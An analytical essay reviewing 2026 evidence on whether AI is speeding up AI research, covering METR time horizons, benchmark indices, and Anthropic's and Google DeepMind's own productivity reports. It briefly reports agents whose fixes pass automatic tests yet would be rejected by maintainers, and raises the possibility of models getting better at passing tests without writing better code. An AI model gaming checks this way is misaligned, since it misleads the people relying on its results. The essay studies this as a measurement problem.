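By December 2026 METR had not published another trial comparing developers working with and without AI. It had instead tested a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 from February or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

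Participants could not hold back tasks that suited AI, because METR chose the task. However, the result covers only one task, and it had a clear numerical target, which is the kind of task agents tend to do well on. The result also does not show how much either model helps compared with working by hand. It does suggest that the gain from AI on this kind of research kept growing after the spring, so estimates from early 2026 may be too low for later models.

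Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a larger trial, in social science, that began in March 2026 with researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. Over six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

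Six months is short for a social science paper, so some of the extra projects may still lead to publications. The control group could also use AI, and a quarter of it used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those who received Claude Code. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering the tool, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They did produce more research than non-adopters, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

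## February to May 2026: did the benchmark curves bend?

A takeoff requires AI models to improve faster than before, however much coding agents help individual researchers. The most direct measures of this are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Both began rising faster around 2024. In spring 2026 some observers thought they saw a second acceleration, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April.

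### METR's revised time horizons

In January METR changed the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
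|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The familiar seven-month figure matches the top row, and the "roughly four months" quoted in 2026 matches the middle one. So the change from seven months to four did not happen in early 2026. It mostly reflects a faster pace in recent years, which the old tasks had also shown.

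The new tasks made the recent trend steeper by lowering the estimated horizons of older models and raising those of newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and are better overall. But changing the tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so small bends in the curve are weak evidence of a change in the pace of progress.

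### A test that ran out of long tasks

METR's estimates for Anthropic's next two frontier models were much higher but much less certain. Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* gives METR's interval for an early version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Announced | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
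| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

If the horizon grew from Opus 4.5's level with a doubling time of 89 days, it would reach about 15 hours by 7 April. With a doubling time of 131 days it would reach 11 hours, and with one of 196 days, 8.6 hours. All three values fall within the interval for Mythos Preview, so its result is consistent with a return to the old pace, a continuation of the new one, or a further acceleration.

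The intervals are wide because a horizon depends mostly on tasks that the model completes about half the time. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of attempts at tasks under four minutes, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that those 82 tasks provide almost no information about its horizon. For Mythos Preview, only five of the 228 tasks were long enough to be informative, by Tokenfeed's count, and the longest takes a person about 30 hours. METR added the model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

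Longer tasks are slow to write. METR staff replying to the "bigger boat" post said that timing people on the earlier tasks had taken several researcher-years, but METR still has human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimates the rest. One person who replied expected the difficulty of writing tasks to grow exponentially with their length while the results became less meaningful, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained.

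### Cotra's retraction

On 14 January the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, withdrew the forecast after METR's result for Opus 4.6. Her new guess was more than 100 hours (*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

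Cotra looked at the 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, rather than taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

Her case for going as high as 100 hours is more speculative. A one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but teams routinely split month-long projects into smaller pieces. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the parts. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough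 might take two months.

Some evidence supports her on very well-specified work. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of bioinformatics tools, a job that Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks. But METR's usual tasks are less precisely specified and too short to test a forecast of 100 hours.

### How much depends on the fitted curve

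METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, examines how much each time horizon depends on the curve METR fits to a model's results. METR had just corrected a term in the calculation that made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In Barry's most striking example, Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if it had succeeded at the tasks of under 15 minutes that it occasionally failed. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it also declines slowly at the long end, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Without them, the curve can drop more steeply, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

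Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Errors in the task lengths probably inflate the horizons as well, since the longest estimates are the most likely to be too high. When Barry tried to correct for this error, his results suggested a reduction of about 30%, but he could not rule out any value from zero to 60%.

A handful of tasks can matter just as much. METR keeps most of its tasks secret but has published 34 of them. On the secret tasks alone, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it did so well on a few published AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine. Opus 4.5, released 73 days earlier, had a horizon of 5.3 hours, so the higher figure for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of about two months and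 the lower figure implies nearly six.

These adjustments mostly affect the newest models, which are closest to the limit of what the test can measure, so they cast more doubt on a bend in early 2026 than on the rise since 2019. Barry found that reasonable choices generally produced estimates within METR's published intervals, and he considered the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

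### Would the faster pace last?

*METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 because the faster pace had come from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a model's training compute, a company can do ten times as much of it and raise the total by only 9%. If it already uses half, the same increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as companies' total computing power.

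The 80% horizons gave this forecast some support. One reader noticed that they had risen quickly until o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope, even though the 50% horizons kept climbing. The two had previously moved together. The slowdown may have begun, or the recent 50% horizons may have been too high. But the 80% horizons may also have been too low, since some of Barry's alternative curves doubled them. METR's data up to Opus 4.6 are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

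A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee more usable code, because an agent succeeds by passing automatic tests. METR found in March that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified produces an acceptable fix for about 40% of the issues. The agents in METR's study worked without human feedback or further tuning, so a programmer who sends a fix back for revision may get more from them.

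The question of acceleration depends more on whether the acceptable share changes. If it stays at half, the benchmark overstates what agents can do but not how quickly they improve. But if newer models get better at passing tests without writing better code, the benchmark overstates their progress too.

### One score from many benchmarks

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, so it can continue after any one of them becomes too easy. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

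score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI) and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

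Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method and lists detecting an acceleration from automated AI research as one of its uses.

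A straight line in ECI does not prove steady progress, because equal steps on the scale are equal only by assumption. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares these steps to IQ points. It also questions whether the 2024 speed-ups in ECI and in time horizons confirm each other. The benchmarks people build depend heavily on the models they have, so both curves could share the same distortion.

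Anthropic adapted the method to make its own index, the AECI. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says the AECI uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks and models link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

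To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier frontier models and another to its later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, so it is poor evidence of a lasting trend.

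### Six months of progress in two, or none to spare

In his spring analysis, Todd noted that Mythos Preview appeared to bring six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, the AECI, but that outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, put it on the existing trend. His best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depended more on mathematics.

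A reader corrected this in the comments. Both readings used the same AECI data but compared Mythos Preview with different models. Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale to compare it with models from OpenAI and Google as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI, so Mythos Preview could be far above the company's own trend and still only match the industry's.

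The conversion was rough. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that one older model's converted score did not match its public one. Todd had also heard that Anthropic's scores were slightly too high because the company had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. Fixing that would bring Mythos Preview even closer to the industry trend. The evidence for a bend therefore concerns only Anthropic.

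### What caused the jump?

A fluke, one of Todd's four explanations, now looks unlikely. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which scored 161.3 on the AECI, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. In September Anthropic reported a score of 162.0 for Mythos 5.1. If a lucky set of benchmarks had inflated Mythos Preview's score, the scores of later models would probably have fallen back towards the earlier trend.

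Catching up remains plausible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who observed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of computer-security benchmarks, so OpenAI soon had a comparable model in at least one field.

The best evidence that Mythos Preview came from an unusually large training run is the score of Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later. Opus 4.7 scored one point above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.8 also stayed on the old trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, inferred that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its size. A better training method should have improved the Opus models too, unless Anthropic had not yet had time to apply it to them.

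It is not certain that size explains everything, because Anthropic has not published how much compute it used. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses an estimate of 10^27 operations and finds that this would roughly match the industry's long-term trend. It could still have been a large step for Anthropic.

Todd also considered whether models might be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that carry over from tasks that take weeks to ones that take months. If so, horizons would grow faster and faster. The reader who corrected the AECI comparison had come to doubt this, because a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well does not automatically become good at guiding a project with a million lines of code.

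The available evidence points against the remaining explanation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster. The company interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not contributed significantly to those gains. Outsiders cannot check this because the details are secret, but the timing supports it. Researchers built Mythos Preview with the help of earlier models, and in February Anthropic's staff estimated that their median gain from Opus 4.6 was only twofold. Even if that is accurate, Kwa's rule of thumb implies that research would go about 1.5 times as fast with computing power held fixed, which is less than the smallest of Anthropic's slope ratios.

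Anthropic added that when it followed up early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Staff reported a fourfold gain from the new model, but the company thought the gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress. Kwa's rule requires only about a 3.5-fold gain, so the two calculations differ sharply on how close Anthropic was to that doubling.

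Mythos 5 was a better test, because staff had been able to use Mythos Preview for months. If each model were speeding up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have risen further above the old trend than its predecessor did, but it was above by about the same amount. It gained 2.4 points in two months, close to the old rate. Mythos 5.1 then added only 0.7 points in about three months, when the old rate would have added more than three points. However, Anthropic recalculates the scale each time, and all these scores are uncertain by several points.

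METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities, but judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. So the released models show one upward step at Anthropic and no clear change of slope after it. In its November assessment, which also used unreleased models, METR reached a different view of Anthropic's pace.

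### Revenue and the other signs to watch

Todd's favourite measure was revenue, because companies cannot easily game it. The revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing fast enough to multiply by eight in a year.

Yet the growth rate of total revenue can rise even when no company's does. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total.

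Anthropic's growth did speed up for a while. Its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which is equivalent to growing 81-fold in a year. Todd thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to sustain that rate. The important question was whether its growth would return to tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's rate after it overtook OpenAI. The two companies' combined revenue kept growing very fast until July, but it is impossible to tell from the combined figure whether Anthropic's own growth had slowed.

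Based on Mythos Preview's AECI score, Todd also expected it to have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, which would again be six months of progress in two months. He later put the 80% horizon at three hours in April, which is consistent with rapid progress but doesn't confirm his prediction.

His other two indicators, the price of computing power and better estimates of how much AI helps researchers, gave no clear sign that research was accelerating.

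## June to November 2026: what the laboratories reported about themselves

From June 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published figures on how much AI was helping them build their models. Only the companies themselves know this, since benchmarks measure just the finished model. Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing many times more code than before and that Claude led a growing share of its research. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

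Anthropic had reasons to want its figures to look large. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published its June essay, *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also wanted laboratories and governments to build the means to verify a joint pause in AI development, and signs of rapid progress strengthen the case for doing so. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who saw in the essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

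### Eight times as much code

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

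The essay attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is an average. If nine out of ten engineers doubled their output and the tenth produced 62 times as much as before, the average increase would also be eightfold.

The share of code that AI writes is an even less reliable guide to productivity. In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Such code can still work and pass review. This weakens one reader's objection that the standard of merged code would have to have fallen a long way, since good companies hold developers responsible for what they merge.

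Even when code is useful, the labour it saves can be hard to measure. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists it among the work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it did not save the company four years of labour.

Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, though many think it caught up with human code during the first half of 2026. The company reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction. In METR's study of its own staff, a similar automated judge rated sessions too highly when users left without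 complaining.

As output grew, people could not review the code fast enough, so Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before anyone merges it. The company tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Anthropic also has more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue, so some of the burden has moved from writing code to deciding what is worth doing.

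### Running experiments and choosing them

Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of these speed-ups depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating them as gains in real training runs.

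In another test, agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

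Choosing what to try is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher took a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

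Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these percentages do not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. As a rough estimate, if Claude wins 64% of comparisons after a poor human choice and 20% after a good one, it would win half of all comparisons only if about two thirds of researchers' choices were poor.

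The improvement between models is more informative, since both were tested on the same 129 moments. The later model won about 17 more of them. With so few cases, each model's win rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the models probably did improve, but the rate of improvement is uncertain.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic described three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls, perhaps because good research judgement cannot come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. In another, AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic considered a stall unlikely and thought the evidence pointed towards the second.

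The company expected progress to compound even if Claude never developed good research judgement. It argued that big ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at that work, so each person can direct much more of it.

This argument supports a large one-time gain better than a compounding one. If people keep the same share of the decisions and cannot make them any faster, automating everything else raises output once and then stops helping. In Anthropic's argument, progress also depends heavily on experiments, which need computing power. The essay's last scenario includes this constraint, with the pace of progress determined by the supply of computing power and by discoveries that use it more efficiently.

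### What Anthropic's staff estimated

Anthropic also asked its staff how much AI helped them. For Opus 4.6, released in February, their estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. By Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa uses to convert labour uplift into research speed, Amodei's figure implies a labour uplift of only 1.3 to 1.4.

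In its February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions poorly, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

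METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. Here a weak survey supported a reassuring conclusion, so staff surveys can mislead in ways other than exaggerating what AI can do.

The March poll was larger, covering 130 people from Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra tasks people take on only because AI makes them easy. Anthropic suspected that many respondents had not thought carefully about this wording, and expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

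METR asked about speed and value separately in its survey of 349 technical workers, and the median reported gain in value was at most twofold. Respondents to the two surveys used different models and had different jobs, so the results do not show how much of the gap comes from the wording of the questions.

### From eight times the code to a twofold gain

In July Kwa tried to estimate the labour uplift at Anthropic without relying on self-reported productivity. Kwa started from the eightfold rise in code and concluded that the uplift for researchers was probably more than twofold, but notes that others at METR disagree.

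Suppose that research output Y depends on the amount of code C and the amount of other work O, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function for this kind of problem:

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

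That formula fixes the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work at 1, but nobody knows the true value, so Kwa tried a more general formula with a range of elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time then spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

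The uplift hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work, because the eightfold increase in code already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If other work is a serious bottleneck, researchers move hours from coding to that work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster. If code can easily replace other work, they move hours into coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same output.

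Kwa also allowed for the possibility that AI helps less with important code than with minor code. In one version, researchers had spent half their coding time on each kind, and AI made minor code 22.6 times faster to write but important code only 2.8 times faster. The uplift fell to 2.49 in that version, and it ranged from 2.33 to 2.66 across the mixes Kwa considered plausible.

### What a sceptic would reject

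The calculation rests on five assumptions:

1. A line of code is worth about as much as it was before AI.
2. Researchers used to spend half of their time coding.
3. AI does not speed up the rest of their work.
4. Researchers divide their time in the way that advances research most.
5. The people Anthropic counts are comparable with those it counted before, and the gains include its researchers.

A sceptic has no reason to reject the third assumption, because dropping it raises the estimate. If AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive, the simple formula gives 3.22.

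The estimated uplift is sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. With eight times the code, the simple formula gives an uplift of exactly 2 when β is one third, and less than 2 when β is lower. Kwa used one half because it was roughly the median answer from people he asked, and says that a fuller analysis should vary it.

Changes in who counts as an engineer are a smaller problem. Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who have written any in the past twelve months. If sales staff started making small changes, they would usually lower the average, which would make the eightfold rise more impressive. The average would be misleadingly high if many occasional contributors had stopped coding, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

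The most questionable assumption is that a line of code is still worth as much as it was. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa took a central value of 1.83, which reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Adjusting for differences between important and minor code then lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

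Extra code can also be concise but barely useful. People at METR have had agents diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a whole statistical analysis for a single check. Someone who uses their time sensibly should stop producing such code when other work is worth more, but they may continue because agents are easy to use and sometimes fun. This also weakens the assumption about how researchers divide their time.

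Nate Rush of METR, a co-author of the 2025 trial, considers a twofold gain plausible but does not think Kwa's argument establishes it. Rush supposes that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that, after adjusting for this, about half of what remains has very little value. On those assumptions, the eightfold rise represents only about 2.5 times as much useful code, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6.

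Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain most of the recent growth. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones. This is a good answer to the objection about wordiness, but a weaker one to the objection that the extra code has little value, because faster agents make people more likely to take on marginal projects. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms gives sceptics some support, since engineers at those firms wrote 30% more code without a significant rise in finished work.

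Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. With computing power held fixed, that makes research 1.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's rule and 1.3 times as fast by Rush's numbers. Both figures are compatible with Anthropic's August risk report, which described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Kwa adds that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule speeds research up by another factor of 1.6 each year. A laboratory's research could therefore speed up a good deal with AI labour accounting for only part of the change.

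### Who leads the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes that companies report how much of their AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the companies divide their computing power. These measures do not depend on lines of code.

Anthropic had its own models rate its work on a scale of how far AI was in charge of it. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks. The word needs care because people still supervised the work that Claude led, and none of Anthropic's work reached the top level of the scale.

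Modest rating errors could not have produced a rise from below 1% to 26% in six months, and a consistent bias in the ratings would distort the level more than the trend. But Claude was rating its own role, and nobody outside Anthropic had checked whether researchers would classify the same projects the same way. The company planned to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, partly so that they could monitor measures like this one.

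The share can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose that in February people led 99 projects and Claude led one. If people still lead 99 in August and Claude leads 35, Claude's share is 26%. The company is doing about a third more projects, but how much faster it makes progress depends on how valuable the extra ones are. Claude's share would also be 26% if it had taken over 25 of the original projects, which would have given people time for other work.

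### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's October filing to go public contained much higher figures for code, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that output per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second quarter and the third, after rising by less than 40% the quarter before. Engineers may have started running far more agents, but the two figures also measure different things. June's figure is the number of lines merged into production code, divided by the number of people who had written code in the past year. The filing's figure is for code "contributed" per engineer, which could count more kinds of code and fewer people.

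The rise from 80% to 90% by September has the same problem, because much of it could come from a broader definition. In June, Anthropic said that its leaders had already put Claude's share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covered only production code and missed some of Claude's lines.

The new figure also cannot simply replace the old one in Kwa's calculation, because his estimate is insensitive to the elasticity of substitution only when code output has risen by a factor of around 7.4. With a factor of 45, the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if the elasticity is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1, and 12.2 if it is 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to make coding about 550 times faster, which is hard to believe. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's agents were producing a huge amount of code by the autumn, but it is a much weaker guide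 to its researchers' productivity than June's figure was.

### Google DeepMind's report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on its new flagship model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed Argon's higher score to more computing power and greater investment in the organisation.

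Seven weeks after Argon's release, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of the laboratory, seemed to give a different account. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

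Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI helping researchers to design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran by itself, and said that people would continue to oversee it. The four models offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so releasing them close together does not mean that Google made four advances in five weeks.

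Kavukcuoglu's statement can still be consistent with the October report. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI may be doing much of the work while progress only continues at its old rate, which would still be faster than progress without AI. A takeoff requires progress to be faster than before, and Google's index showed no sign of that. He offered no figure that would contradict the index.

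### Why Anthropic and Google reported different things

Anthropic and Google disagree less when their figures for the same quantity are compared. Anthropic's largest figures are for code and output per person, while Google's main finding is about the overall pace of progress. As late as August, Anthropic claimed less than a doubling of that pace. Google's staff also had AI write most of their code, but the company did not see its progress speed up.

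A modest acceleration would be difficult to see in an index of capabilities. A laboratory whose models normally gain 15 points a year, which is close to Anthropic's old rate on its own index, would gain only about two extra points in six months if AI sped up its progress by a factor of 1.3. Anthropic's scores are uncertain by more than that. Google's steady index is therefore evidence against a large speed-up, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

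The two measures of AI's independence are also hard to compare. Google's figure implies that about 12% of code changes needed no human help. Anthropic's 26% is the share of research and development work led by Claude, and people supervised all of it. Anthropic's figure could be higher simply because work can count as led by Claude even when someone steps in.

Google may also have been in a worse position to benefit from AI. In August SemiAnalysis reported that many people had left DeepMind's reinforcement learning teams and that the laboratory allocated its computing power poorly. It gave the laboratory no chance of ever having the best model again. Argon's above-trend score two months later makes that forecast look too confident. But Google attributed the score to more computing power and organisational investment, which fits the diagnosis that problems with computing power and organisation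 had been holding the laboratory back. If so, Google's experience is a poor guide to how much AI could speed up a better-supplied laboratory.

The purpose of each document probably also affected its tone. Evidence that AI is accelerating its own development is good publicity in an interview about new products, but in a safety report it is a warning sign that a company may have to respond to with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports and system cards are similarly more cautious about the overall speed-up than its June essay, which says that AI already makes the company "move much faster". The documents can differ in this way without anyone having been dishonest, because each emphasises a different quantity.

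Comparable figures from OpenAI would help show whether Anthropic or Google was the exception. But OpenAI's February announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex gave only examples, and Epoch AI's study of the Codex repository covers engineers building a coding tool. Their output does not show how quickly OpenAI's researchers were improving its models.

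## April to December 2026: does the acceleration show in public results?

Outsiders cannot check most of the figures that laboratories publish about themselves, but anyone can count commits, security flaws, proofs and speed records. By late 2026, activity such as commits had risen sharply almost everywhere, but results such as proofs were coming faster in only some fields.

### Code and finished software

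GitHub is the largest website for storing and sharing code. Its annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), gave an average of 43.2 million merged pull requests a month, up 23% on the year before. In the year to September 2026 the total was 1.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), or about 108 million a month, two and a half times the earlier average.

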